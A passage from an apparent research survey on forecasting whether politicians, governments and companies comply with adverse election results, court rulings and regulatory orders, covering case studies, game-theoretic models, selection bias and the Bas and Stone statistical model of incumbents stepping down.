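# Forecasting whether powerful actors will honour formal outcomes they lose

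## What is being predicted, and why it is hard to observe

Elections, court judgments and regulators' orders settle disputes only if the losing side complies. Research on predicting whether it will is scattered across political science, law and the study of forecasting. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because an injunction or a refused licence restrains an AI developer only if the developer obeys.

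On 25 October 2026 two politicians lost elections and reacted in opposite ways. In Serbia, Aleksandar Vučić, who had led the country for 14 years, conceded about an hour and a half after the polls closed (Gec and Spike, *Serbia's Aleksandar Vucic concedes election defeat to Opposition*, 2026). His coalition won 103 seats against 140 for a student-backed list, and he promised the new parliament that his group would not obstruct it (Xinhua, *Serbia's new parliament formally constituted*, 2026).

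In Brazil, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro lost the presidential runoff to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by more than four million votes. That night he said it was impossible to recognise the result. Three days later he was calling himself the "true president-elect", as Alejandro González Ruiz recounts in *Why Latin America's Losers Won't Concede* (Journal of Democracy, 2026).

### What counts as losing, and what counts as complying

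A formal outcome is the result of an agreed or legally binding procedure, such as an election result, a court judgment, a regulator's order or a board vote. An adverse outcome for an actor is one that goes against that actor.

It isn't always obvious which result is the formal one. Colombia holds a quick preliminary count with no legal effect, then a binding canvass led by judges and electoral officials (Xinhua, *Leftist candidate Cepeda concedes defeat in Colombia's presidential election*, 2026). In June 2026 the preliminary count put Iván Cepeda about one percentage point behind, and he at first rejected it. He was not refusing to honour a formal outcome, because no binding result had yet gone against him. He conceded three days after the vote, with the canvass almost finished, while still alleging vote-buying and American interference (Alsema, *Ivan Cepeda concedes defeat in Colombia's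 presidential election*, 2026).

Compliance means doing what the adverse outcome requires, in substance and on time. The loser's actions are better evidence of it than the loser's announcements. Yahya Jammeh, president of the Gambia for 22 years, conceded on state television on 2 December 2016 but rejected the result within eight days, as Human Rights Watch's *Gambia* (2016) records. Vučić's concession is more solid, but the handover is not yet finished. The new parliament met on 17 November and has 90 days from that date to elect a government. In late November, Kleinschmidt's *Machtwechsel in Serbien* (2026) described him as slowing the transfer of power.

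Bolsonaro's case raises a different problem. A defeated president has to hand over the office, while a defeated challenger only has to leave the winner alone, so a refusal to concede can be objectionable without breaking any obligation. It also matters whom the forecast is about. Bolsonaro's party accepted the defeat but he did not (Kahn 2026, *Bolsonaro's party accepts Brazil election defeat, but he refuses to concede*), so "will the Bolsonaro side accept?" has no single answer.

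An actor that loses can respond in many ways that fall between obedience and defiance. Suppose a regulator orders an AI developer to take a model off the market by 1 March.

| Response | What the developer does | Is it compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Withdraws the model by 1 March | Yes, even if it is also appealing |
| Delay | Withdraws it in June | Not on time |
| Partial compliance | Closes the public app but goes on selling access to businesses | Only in part |
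| Getting the rule changed | Lobbies the legislature to abolish the regulator's power | Yes, if the model stays off the market in the meantime |
| Leaving the jurisdiction | Moves its staff and servers abroad | Only if it also stops serving customers in the country |
| Open refusal | Goes on selling the model and announces that it will not obey | No |

Open refusal is the easiest of these to recognise. Delay and partial compliance cause most of the difficulty, especially when the actor insists in legal language that it is obeying (legalistic noncompliance). A yes-or-no forecast therefore needs a definition of compliance fixed in advance. Without one, "Will the developer comply?" can resolve either way in the June case, and two forecasters may give different answers even though they expect the developer to do the same thing.

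The order itself may be vague. *Rational Remedies* (2019), a study of how judges get states to meet their international obligations, treats this vagueness as partly deliberate. A precise order puts the most pressure on the government, while a flexible one lets people who know local conditions work out the details. A poor compliance record therefore doesn't clearly show that a court is weak, since its judges may have taken on harder problems and worded their orders loosely. Kapiszewski and Taylor similarly argue in *Compliance* that it is difficult to infer how far domestic courts' rulings are obeyed, and why.

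An actor that obeys an order while lawfully appealing against it is complying, and so is a candidate who asks for a recount and accepts the result. Appeals are part of the procedure because first results are sometimes wrong. González Ruiz gives the example of Honduras in 2017, where irregularities in the count led the Organization of American States to call for a new election. Counting every challenge as defiance would group a candidate who has a good case with one who intends to stay in office whatever the court decides.

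A loser's conduct helps distinguish a legal challenge from a refusal to accept the result. The Gambian constitution gave Jammeh ten days to petition the Supreme Court, but on television he rejected the results "in totality" and recommended a fresh election, although international observers had praised the vote as transparent, according to DW's *Gambia's president rejects election defeat* (2016). Bolsonaro's call for annulment, made partly on the grounds that officials had extended voting hours, would have been unremarkable as a court filing. The next day the head of the electoral court, whom Bolsonaro's father had appointed to the Supreme Court, said that the extension had not changed the result, as MercoPress reported in *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son's case* (2026). Two days after that, Bolsonaro proclaimed himself president-elect, which was not an appeal to any authority.

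Some theorists, including the political scientist Adam Przeworski, define noncompliance more broadly. According to the website Good Authority's summary of his argument, a powerful group fails to comply when it sets out to destroy other people's confidence in democratic institutions, even if it overturns no result. By that definition, Bolsonaro had already failed to comply by 28 October. If compliance only means doing what the outcome requires, the answer depends on what he did after that date. This narrower test is easier to score but misses some real damage.

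### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

"Will the president refuse to leave?" can be a question about the chance that she loses, about the chance that she refuses if she has lost, or about the chance that both things happen. The three are linked by a multiplication:

P(loses and refuses) = P(loses) × P(refuses, given that she has lost)

Suppose a hypothetical president has a 30% chance of losing an election and a 40% chance of refusing to leave if she loses. The chance of observing a refusal is then 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. In 100 such elections, she would win about 70, lose and leave in about 18, and lose and refuse to leave in about 12. Her conditional probability of compliance, the probability that she leaves given that she has lost, is 18 out of 30, or 60%.

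A newspaper could accurately report a 12% chance of a refusal, but that sounds far more comforting than a 60% chance that the president would accept a loss. The figure would be the same for a president with an 80% chance of losing and a 15% chance of refusing to accept a loss, since 0.80 × 0.15 is also 12%. It also changes for reasons unrelated to her willingness to leave. If bad polls raise her chance of losing from 30% to 60%, the chance of a refusal doubles to 24%. If she packs the electoral commission so that it will never announce her defeat, the figure falls towards zero, even though she is no more law-abiding than before.

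To judge whether a rule binds, a forecaster needs the conditional probability that an actor will comply if it loses. Bas and Stone define democracy this way in *Probabilistic Democracy*, as "the probability of stepping down, conditional on losing an election".

### The selection problem

That probability is hard to estimate because we can observe how an actor treats a defeat only after the actor has lost, and the actors who lose are not a random sample. This selection problem arises in at least three ways.

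An actor who would refuse to accept a loss may prevent it from being declared at all. In Venezuela in 2024, the authorities proclaimed Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results. Journal of Democracy notes that opposition tally sheets, which the Carter Center judged credible, showed a decisive victory for his opponent. A data set built from official results records a win for Maduro and omits his refusal to accept defeat. Samples of officially declared losers therefore leave out the most thorough refusers and overstate how often losers accept defeat.

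People who expect a refusal may also avoid imposing the loss. Voters may re-elect a leader they dislike because they fear violence if she loses and refuses to leave. Bas and Stone tested this on 932 observations of competitive national elections between 1945 and 2008. They compared a model in which voters consider the risk of refusal with one in which voters assume that the loser will leave. The first model did better in about 60% of the observations, including 63% of those where the leader had a military background and 51% of the rest. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing how well the models fit rather than from asking voters what they feared, but the pattern is strongest roughly where the theory predicts.

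Judges and regulators can make the same calculation, which could distort the record of compliance. Suppose 100 companies deserve an adverse ruling, and 50 of them would obey it. A cautious regulator rules against 40 of the companies that would obey and only 10 of those that would not. The recorded compliance rate is then 80%, although only 50% of the whole group would comply. If the regulator then ruled against the remaining 50 companies, only 10 of them, or 20%, would comply.

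The last difficulty is that a conditional forecast never resolves if the actor wins. Bas and Stone's example is Vladimir Putin's victory in Russia in 2018. He may well have had majority support, but he may also have been unwilling to leave had he lost, and his victory left that untested. If 100 forecasts concern actors with a 30% chance of losing, only about 30 can ever be checked. One response is to rely only on handovers that have already happened. An earlier measure of Przeworski's did this by classing a country as democratic only after power had passed peacefully to the opposition. That rule seldom misclassifies a dictatorship as a democracy, but it does misclassify many countries whose leaders would have accepted defeat but kept winning.

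Selection can also make observed compliance too low. Companies that intend to obey may settle before the court rules, so those that receive judgments are a more stubborn group. Losers may also differ from winners before the election. Kuipers (2026), in *Losing candidates trust elections slightly less, but they still back democracy*, points out that people who already distrusted the system may have been likelier to lose, so comparing the two groups only afterwards gives a biased answer. He therefore interviewed 800 candidates for local legislatures in Indonesia twice before the 2024 election and once after it. That method works for studying attitudes among hundreds of minor candidates, but for heads of government there are far fewer cases and no such interviews. Researchers have instead used statistical models that jointly estimate the chance of losing and the chance of leaving office.

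### Base rates and scores

A forecaster who knows little about an actor can start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If 200 incumbents lost elections and 160 of them stepped down, the base rate of compliance is 80%. The set of cases is called the reference class, and choosing it takes most of the judgement. Suppose 40 of those 200 incumbents governed countries that had never had a peaceful handover, and 20 of the 40 stepped down. For a leader in such a country, the base rate is 80% in the wide class and 50% in the narrow one. The cases in the narrow class are more like hers, but there are only a fifth as many of them.

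Forecasters have to choose their cases before they look at how the losers behaved. González Ruiz's examples of losers who disputed a count or a result include presidential elections since 2022 in Brazil (twice), Peru, Colombia, Ecuador and Honduras. He picked them to illustrate disputes, so they don't imply a base rate of 100%. A list of entrenched rulers who conceded promptly would be just as misleading, because it would leave out everyone who refused. It would include Vučić as well as Mokgweetsi Masisi of Botswana, who in 2024 conceded before the final results were out, ending his party's 58 years in power, as Motseta (2024) reported in *Seismic change in Botswana*.

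Calibration, one of two common ways to judge forecasts once outcomes are known, is the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of compliance in 50 cases and the actors comply in 40, she is well calibrated at that level. If they comply in only 30, she has overestimated compliance. Small samples make calibration hard to judge. With ten cases at 80%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer compliances about one time in eight by chance.

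Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with compliance scored as 1 and refusal as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% has a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the actor complies and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it refuses. If the forecast is 80% in each of five cases, and actors comply in four and refuse in one, the mean squared error is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16.

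The forecaster in this example scored 0.16 by saying 80% every time, and could not tell the one refuser from the rest. That score is better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but it doesn't show skill. Where compliance is common, a skilled forecaster has to beat the score earned by always giving the base rate. If 95% of losers comply, saying 95% every time scores about 0.05.

A forecaster can also score well because the question was badly chosen. Two forecasters might agree that the president in the earlier example has a 30% chance of losing, but one thinks she would refuse to accept a loss 40% of the time and the other 10%. Asked whether there will be a refusal, they answer 12% and 3%. If she wins, their squared errors are 0.0144 and 0.0009, so the second forecaster scores better, even though her win doesn't show which of them was right about how she would respond to losing. Asking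 only what she would do if she lost, and cancelling the question if she wins, removes this unearned credit but leaves about 70 in every 100 such questions unscored.

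## Theories of why losers comply

Any one actor loses too rarely for forecasters to rely on its record alone, so they also need a theory of why losers comply. The most influential theory, from Przeworski's 1991 book *Democracy and the Market*, is that losers comply out of self-interest, because a party with a good chance of winning later may do better by waiting than by fighting now. Przeworski doubts that losers comply out of a sense of duty, and wrote in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) that he knew "no evidence to the effect that participation induces compliance".

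In his starkest illustration, a coin toss, possibly a biased one, decides who governs instead of voters. The losers would gain in the short run by rebelling, but if they have a good enough chance in later tosses, they do better by accepting this one. The winners face a similar choice at the end of their term, when they could cancel the next toss and risk a rebellion. If each side prefers to keep following the tosses, given what it expects the other to do, the arrangement is self-enforcing and no outside power has to police it.

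### The loser's choice as an inequality

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, put this argument into algebra. A simplified version for the losing side needs five symbols:

- R is the value of one term in office.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next term counts compared with this one.
- p is the chance of winning each later election.
- q is the chance that a refusal succeeds, which gives the loser power for good.
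- c is the cost of the conflict, which the loser pays whether or not the refusal succeeds.

A loser who accepts defeat gets nothing this term and an expected p·R in each later term. With discounting, those later terms add up to d·p·R/(1 − d). A loser who refuses has a chance q of holding office now and in every later term, which is worth q·R/(1 − d), but pays c. The loser therefore complies if

d·p·R/(1 − d) ≥ q·R/(1 − d) − c

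The table works this out for R = 1 and d = 0.8, so every value is in terms of office.

| Case | p | q | Value of accepting | Value of refusing, before c | Smallest c that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The loser controls the army | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The loser has little hope of winning again | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

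Losing the electorate for good does about as much damage here as gaining control of the army.

Leaving office may also bring harm, such as prosecution. Suppose that harm is as large as the value of one term in office. If refusing would avoid it altogether, accepting defeat in the first case is worth 1 instead of 2, and c has to reach 2 for the loser to comply. But a refusal that fails probably ends in prosecution too. If it always does, refusing removes only 60% of the danger, and c has to reach 1.6. An amnesty or a safe exile makes leaving office less harmful, which lowers the c needed.

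In this formula, patience makes a loser readier to wait for the next election only if p is larger than q. Raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 in the first case raises the smallest sufficient c from 1 to 1.5, because a patient actor also puts more value on holding power permanently.

The winner must also be willing to keep holding elections. In Fearon's own version, two parties compete for office, and fighting over it destroys part of its value. Democracy survives only if each party's chance of winning an election is close enough to its chance of winning a fight. If fighting destroys 20% of the value of office and the richer party would win a fight 60% of the time, that party has to win between 48% and 68% of elections. Below 48% it prefers to fight, and above 68% its opponent does. If the army's support raises the richer party's chance of winning a fight to 90%, the range rises to between 72% and 92%.

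A good chance of winning later isn't enough to make a loser comply. Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, make this their main objection to Przeworski. A party with more supporters is more likely to win an election (p) but also more likely to win a fight (q), so p and q tend to rise together. In the formula, a small party with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2 complies if c is at least 0.6. An evenly matched party with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 complies only if c is at least 1, even though it is five times as likely to win an election.

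Chacón and colleagues first compare two former British colonies. At independence in the 1960s, people of East Indian descent made up about 70% of the population in Mauritius and about half in Guyana. Voting followed ethnic lines, so the opposing coalition could hope to win only in Guyana. Guyana became a one-party state, while Mauritius became a competitive democracy. Chacón and colleagues then use data from 1946 to 1950 to study La Violencia, the conflict between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives. The fighting was worse in municipalities where the two parties had similar support. This evidence concerns violence between party supporters rather than candidates who rejected a result, but it counts against any simple rule that close competition makes losers comply.

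Przeworski's cross-country figures suggest the opposite. He reports that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Both findings could be right if some parties keep the means to fight after they lose their voters. Przeworski argues that an election result partly indicates who would win a war, which discourages the losers from starting one, but he concedes that it is a less reliable indicator once professionals do the fighting.

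### Where the cost of refusing comes from

Part of c is destruction. Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, argues that democracy survives in rich countries because too much is at stake in turning against it. Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga (2021), in *Vote or Fight?*, estimate that every $100 spent on soldiers does about $2,000 of damage. But they disagree with Przeworski about wealth: in their data, a country's income matters only relative to the world's most productive economies, not in absolute terms.

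The rest of c has to come from people who resist. No single citizen can remove a president who controls the police, and protest is dangerous unless many others join. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) mentions reports that the Syrian government ordered snipers to shoot ten people at each demonstration. A protester's risk of being shot would then be one in 100 in a crowd of 1,000 and one in 10,000 in a crowd of 100,000. Each person's decision therefore depends on how many others they expect to turn out.

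Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rulers as a coordination problem of this kind. In his game, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups, and only a joint challenge can stop her. A group that the ruler has left alone, or even favoured, has a reason to help the other, because if it doesn't, it can't expect help when the ruler violates its own rights.

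Fearon asks how citizens can coordinate when each knows only how the government has treated him. In his model, if small protests go unnoticed, a ruler who faces no rebellion gives the citizens nothing. Elections solve the problem in two ways. Everyone can see whether the vote took place on the appointed date, so if it is cancelled, all citizens learn at the same moment that it is time to act. If it is held, the result pools what they privately know about the ruler's performance, and everyone can see whether a ruler who lost has left. The threshold need not be 50%, and the equilibrium works even with a rule of unanimity, provided that everyone knows which rule will trigger a revolt.

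The loser leaves because she expects a revolt if she stays, so the revolt never happens. This makes forecasting harder, because c is most difficult to observe where it is most effective.

In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) considers two ways the arrangement can fail. First, if the army is loyal to the governing side, that side may do better by fighting than by accepting defeat. The chance of winning a later election can make it willing to leave again, but voters then have less control over politicians. Second, a ruler may commit fraud too subtle to give citizens a clear moment to act, for example by banning one opponent, buying one television station and padding the vote in a few districts. Election observers can help by announcing that a vote was fraudulent, but if several teams disagree, they may only add to the confusion.

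Little and colleagues work out when a legal rule can coordinate protest. In their model, an election is only a noisy public measure of the incumbent's popularity. If the measure is accurate and society isn't too polarised, some results could lead to either a large protest or a small one, depending on what people expect of each other. The legal threshold can then determine which happens, and an incumbent who falls below it leaves at once. Otherwise, the size of the protest depends on how unpopular the incumbent is, regardless of the legal threshold. In that case, incumbents often wait to see how many people protest, and some leave only under pressure from protesters, as Slobodan Milošević did in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia after fraudulent elections.

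An unclear result weakens the threat of protest further. Duley and Gai's *Electoral Integrity, the Concession of Power, and the Disciplining Role of Protests* (2024) extends the same model to citizens who suspect that the election itself was flawed. Suppose a man who loathes the president sees that she has lost only narrowly. If he trusts the count, he concludes that he dislikes her more than most people do, and he can roughly estimate how many would join him in the street. If he suspects foreign interference or a faulty count, he can't tell whether he is unusual or the result is wrong, so his estimate of the crowd becomes vague. Other citizens have the same difficulty, and they all know this, so the president has less to fear from refusing to concede.

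Duley and Gai conclude that electoral rules in advanced democracies are less resilient than the standard model suggests. A University of Auckland summary, *Why do some politicians cling to power after electoral defeat?* (2023), lists gerrymandering, social media campaigns and litigation among the things that can cast doubt on a result. A leader who expects to lose therefore has a reason to spread doubt before the vote. It is enough to leave people unsure what everyone else believes, even if she doesn't convince them that the count is false.

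In many countries the public is too weak to punish anyone, yet losers still leave. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) argues that the threat there comes from rival members of the elite, who could mount a coup. Earlier models overlook that a leader who refuses to go can offer these rivals a deal in which she stays for now and elections resume later. A coup is risky for the rivals, and if they would accept the deal instead, the threat of a coup was never credible. In the paper's model, voters make the threat credible even though they have no power of their own. A leader who defies an election becomes less popular, so she can no longer offer her rivals the same terms as before.

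### Courts and companies

Courts have no army to enforce their rulings against a government. The political scientist Georg Vanberg's public enforcement model offers a reason for politicians to comply anyway, which is that voters may punish them at the next election if they don't. This requires that voters support the court and can see that a politician is evading its ruling, which they can't do if they haven't heard of the ruling or don't understand it. Vanberg's main case is Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, who accepted a very unwelcome constitutional ruling because the court had strong public support. His attempts to persuade Germans that he could ignore some decisions seem to have increased opposition to him.

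Staton (2004), in *Judicial Policy Implementation in Mexico City and Mérida*, adds that citizens may be willing but unable to punish a politician. For example, a governor might gain 10 by evading a ruling but lose 40 if voters punished him. If there is a 70% chance that voters want to punish him and a 50% chance that they can if they want to, his expected loss is 14, so he obeys. If rigged elections cut the second probability to 10% while the court stays just as popular, his expected loss falls to 2.8, so he evades the ruling.

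Staton compares two Mexican politicians from the same party. In August 2000 the Supreme Court required President Ernesto Zedillo to have records of a bank rescue released to Congress, and he issued the order within hours. The following spring the Court told Víctor Cervera, the governor of Yucatán, to obey earlier rulings that had replaced an electoral council stacked in his party's favour. He replied that the decision contained "more political ingredients than juridical", promised to comply, and released the new council's money 12 days after the deadline, with a month left before the election. Staton attributes the difference to what voters could do to each man. Two cases can't rule out other explanations, such as the difference in stakes. Zedillo was in his last months as president and only had to release records, while Cervera stood to lose control over an election his party was about to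 fight.

For companies, economists usually compare the gain from disobeying with the expected penalty, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. A company complies if

G ≤ s·F

where G is what it gains by disobeying, s is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, and F is the size of the penalty. If ignoring an order saves $50 million and the penalty is $200 million, the company obeys when s is at least 25%.

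When an order names a company, unlike a general law, the authorities already know where to look, so open refusal is easy to detect. It is less certain whether a judge will treat partial compliance as disobedience, and how long the regulator will take to pursue it. Delay can be profitable even when punishment is certain. A company that makes $2 million a day in profit from a product can pay a fine of $1 million a day indefinitely, so a daily fine works only if it exceeds the profit or keeps growing.

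The penalty formula also leaves out the future, which the election formula includes. A drug company that defies its regulator this year needs approval for another drug next year, and that prospect gives it a reason to comply, as p does for a political party. The penalty formula also treats the company as one decision-maker, but shareholders pay the fine while executives choose whether to obey. The threat of detention for contempt of court may therefore sway executives when a fine on the company would not.

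### What the theories leave out

A leader may comply because she thinks refusing would be wrong, even if she would gain by it. A theorist can add guilt to c, but nobody can measure it before the loss, and a model with an adjustable amount of guilt can fit any outcome afterwards. Norms also don't always favour compliance. Fearon observes that in a bitter contest almost any faction could believe it is right to keep the other side out. Norms may matter more through other people's beliefs. In Vanberg's model, the public's respect for the court gives even a politician who doesn't share it a reason to obey.

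Losers also misjudge their position. They decide using their own estimate of q, which may be far from the true value. If p is still 0.5 and conflict lowers the payoff by 0.5, a true q of 0.3 makes refusing worth 1 and accepting worth 2, so a well-informed loser leaves. A loser whose advisers have persuaded her that q is 0.6 values refusing at 2.5, so she fights and probably fails. Levine and colleagues include such errors in their model, where optimism about the damage leads to fighting and pessimism leads to voting.

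All these formulas treat the loser as a single person, but a president who refuses to leave needs officials and soldiers to carry out her orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, analyse rulers who depend on administrators. An official asked to do something illegal wants to know whether his colleagues will go along with it. A well-known law can align their expectations, so that each refuses because he expects the others to refuse. Dragu and Polborn apply this to human rights law, but the same reasoning covers an order to ignore an election or an injunction. On this account, q depends on how many people's help the loser needs to defy the outcome, and AI could reduce that number.

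### Why a good explanation can forecast badly

The theories have had some success in predicting averages, but a forecaster usually has to predict what one loser will do. Levine and colleagues estimated their model from data on attempts to seize power by force since 1815. The model then predicted well how often countries at different levels of relative income would choose their rulers by voting.

Predictions about which losers will comply have a mixed record. In Levine and colleagues' model, incumbents are more willing to fight than oppositions because they can mobilise supporters more easily. But the political scientist Anne Meng found that incumbents and their chosen successors concede more often than other losing candidates (summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Presidential Election Concessions*). Selection may explain part of this, since incumbents who are willing to fight can often prevent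 an official defeat and so are not counted among the losers. Opposition candidates also have better reasons to refuse to concede when the vote was unfair. The mechanism itself is also in doubt, since formal models often simply assume that the risk of mass protest is the main deterrent to rigging elections (Harvey 2023).

Forecasts are also likely to be poor because a game can have several equilibria. Two countries with the same p, q and R can then behave differently because their citizens expect different things of each other. In the coordination models, legal rules can matter only because this is possible, so a theorist can't remove the possibility without losing the explanation of how they matter.

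Small errors also matter near the threshold. With the numbers used earlier, misjudging q by 0.1 shifts the smallest sufficient c by half a term in office. If a forecaster thinks q is between 0.5 and 0.7, the smallest sufficient c is 0.5 terms on the low estimate and 1.5 on the high one. The formula gives no firm answer for any loser whose c falls between those figures.

The quantities can also change during the dispute. As Good Authority explains, a party that tries to overturn one election gives its opponents reason to fear that they will never win again if it returns to power. Their p falls, and they become less willing to accept the next defeat. A country can move from mutual compliance to mutual refusal this way without any change in its wealth or constitution.

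### Indicators that the theories imply

Forecasters should therefore look for evidence on each term of the inequality, since each raises or lowers the conditional probability of compliance. They should estimate the size of each effect from data on past losses and, for public punishment, from experiments.

| What to look for before the loss | What it affects | Compliance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Past losers have returned to power, or the company will need the regulator's approval again | p | More likely |
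| The loser's allies command the army or the police | q | Less likely |
| A refusal needs the cooperation of many officials or employees who could say no | q | More likely |
| The loser faces prosecution or ruin after giving way | Cost of leaving | Less likely |
| The procedure has a fixed date, known rules and a count that both sides trust | c | More likely |
| The actor has spent months casting doubt on the procedure | c | Less likely |
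| The public supports the court and is able to punish a politician who defies it | c | More likely |
| The order is precise enough for outsiders to recognise disobedience | c, or s for a company | More likely |
| Penalties exceed the gain from delay, and the authorities have collected them before | s and F | More likely |

The table omits the margin of defeat because the theories conflict on how it affects compliance. A narrow loss suggests the loser could win next time, which favours compliance. But it also suggests she has enough supporters to make a refusal work, and leaves more room for doubt about the count.

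## Statistical models of incumbents who lose elections

Records of past elections can show how much some of these indicators matter. Bas and Stone's model is the most direct attempt to use these records. It estimates the conditional probability of compliance from 932 national elections in which several parties were legal, at least one opposition party took part, and voters had a choice of candidates.

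### Telling lost elections from stolen ones

In the model, a single voter who stands for the whole electorate first re-elects or rejects the leader. A rejected leader then either steps down or manipulates the result and announces that she has won. The data record only whether the leader stepped down, so they don't distinguish a leader who was re-elected from one who stole the election.

Let v be the probability that the voter rejects the leader, and s the probability that a rejected leader steps down. The conditional probability of compliance is s. It depends on U, the value to the leader of stepping down minus the value of manipulating the result. Bas and Stone build U from facts about the leader, the country and the wider world, and add a random term to each option for everything they can't measure. This gives

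s = Φ(U/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent random terms is √2 times as spread out as either term.

The voter looks ahead to what the leader will do. If A is the value to the voter of a peaceful departure and B the value of a stolen election, both compared with simply re-electing the leader, then

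v = Φ((s·A + (1 − s)·B)/√2)

Suppose A is 1 and B is −2, so the voter would like a new leader but dreads a stolen election. If s is 0.9, the voter rejects the leader with probability 0.69. If s is 0.5, that probability falls to 0.36, even though the voter's opinion of the leader hasn't improved.

An election after which the leader stepped down has probability v·s under the model, and any other election has probability 1 − v·s. The computer searches for the coefficients that make the whole record most probable, which means maximising

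ln L = Σ ln(v·s) over the departures + Σ ln(1 − v·s) over the other elections

Bas and Stone estimate that in an average case, with every variable at its mean or most common value, the leader has a 0.78 probability of losing (v) and a losing leader has a 0.69 probability of leaving (s). In 100 such elections, about 54 leaders would lose and leave, 24 would lose and stay, and 22 would win. A researcher would see only that 54 leaders left and 46 stayed in office.

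However, other pairs of numbers fit the same record. If v were 0.60 and s 0.90, 54 leaders in 100 would still leave, but the country would be far more law-abiding. The model separates the two probabilities partly by assuming that some variables affect only one side, for example that economic growth affects only the voter's decision and political polarisation only the leader's. These assumptions are debatable, since a recession could also weaken a leader's hold on the army.

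Bas and Stone also add a few elections whose true result they are confident of. They treat incumbents' victories in 11 rich democracies, including the United States, Britain and Sweden, as real wins. They treat 11 other elections as manipulated defeats, including Ukraine's first vote of 2004, Zimbabwe's in 2008 and two each in Haiti and Togo. The model assigns a known win probability 1 − v and a known manipulated defeat probability v·(1 − s). In simulations, adding a few of these known cases substantially reduced the error in the estimates, and further cases helped progressively less.

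The measure relies on expert judgement, though Bas and Stone present it as free of expert bias, because the political scientist Susan Hyde identified the manipulated elections used as anchors. The anchors may also account for some of the large effect of income, since all the known wins come from rich countries and most of the known thefts from poor ones.

### What raises and lowers the chance of stepping down

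The table gives the main effects on s, from a starting value of 0.69. For income, polarisation, treaty ratification and distance from the United States, it shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a variable is spread.

| Indicator | Change in s, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent stepped down after the previous election | +23.5 | 15.9 to 31.1 |
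| Income per person is $10,000 higher | +20.1 | 14.9 to 25.3 |
| The country votes less like the United States at the United Nations | +11.1 | 5.3 to 17.0 |
| Politics is more polarised | −11.9 | −22.6 to −1.2 |
| More countries have ratified the Convention against Torture (53% instead of 24%) | −16.4 | −23.1 to −9.7 |
| The leader has a military background | −22.6 | −35.5 to −9.6 |

In a separate version of the model, leaders in parliamentary systems were 13 percentage points more likely to step down than presidents, but Bas and Stone had to drop 27% of the elections because of missing data. Urbanisation and the number of soldiers per person, which they use to measure how easily a leader could repress protest, had no clear effect.

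A forecaster can't add these percentages together, because the model adds the coefficients inside Φ, where a previous departure adds 1.353 and a military background subtracts 0.829.

| Leader | U | U/√2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Previous incumbent stepped down | 2.05 | 1.45 | 0.93 |
| Military background | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Both | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

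Indicators change the predicted probability most for leaders whose behaviour is most uncertain. A previous departure raises it by 24 points for a leader who starts at 0.69, but by about 34 for one who starts at 0.46, because there is more room to rise. Adding the percentage-point changes would therefore put the leader with both features at about 0.70, whereas the formula gives 0.81.

The military category is broad enough to include Vladimir Putin, a former KGB colonel, and Nobusuke Kishi, Japan's prime minister from 1957 to 1960, who had been minister of commerce and industry in the wartime government. Largely because Kishi is coded as military, the estimate for Japan drops below 50% while he is in office. Applying the 22.6-point penalty to a new leader therefore requires a judgment about whether that leader counts as military.

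### Prosecution, protection and life after office

Bas and Stone interpret the torture-convention result as a sign that leaders stay in power because they fear prosecution. A country that has ratified the convention can prosecute a foreign former dictator who has fled there, so each ratification leaves a defeated leader with fewer safe places to retire. By 2016, 72.5% of United Nations members had ratified. Bas and Stone associate that level with a 37-point fall in s, but this looks like a mistake, because their coefficient implies a fall of 27 points, from 0.69 to 0.42.

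Even the smaller figure is weak evidence about prosecution. The share of countries that have ratified is the same for every leader in a given year, and it has mostly risen since the 1980s, so the coefficient could reflect anything else that changed over those decades. For example, Bas and Stone note that most authoritarian governments held no elections before the end of the Cold War, and most now do. A better test would compare leaders who had reason to fear prosecution with leaders in the same years who did not.

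The evidence on foreign protection is weaker still. Bas and Stone suggest that leaders close to the United States escape criticism for stealing an election and may get help against protesters. But the effect on leaders is not statistically significant when Cold War elections and later ones are analysed separately. A real effect could lose significance this way because each period has fewer elections, but the finding deserves little weight in a forecast about a leader today.

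If leaders stay in office because they fear leaving, the prospect of a comfortable life afterwards should make them more willing to go. Bas and Stone give this as one of two explanations for the effect of income; the other is that richer societies can mount stronger opposition. *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (Brown and Treadwell, 2025) recommends offering former African leaders diplomatic posts, fellowships and prizes. It gives many examples of ex-presidents who received such posts, but doesn't compare them with leaders who had no such prospects. The best-known prize, the Ibrahim Prize, has had only six regular winners since 2007, and Uganda's long-serving president, Yoweri Museveni, has said he isn't poor enough for it to sway him.

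### Ruling parties that kept winning

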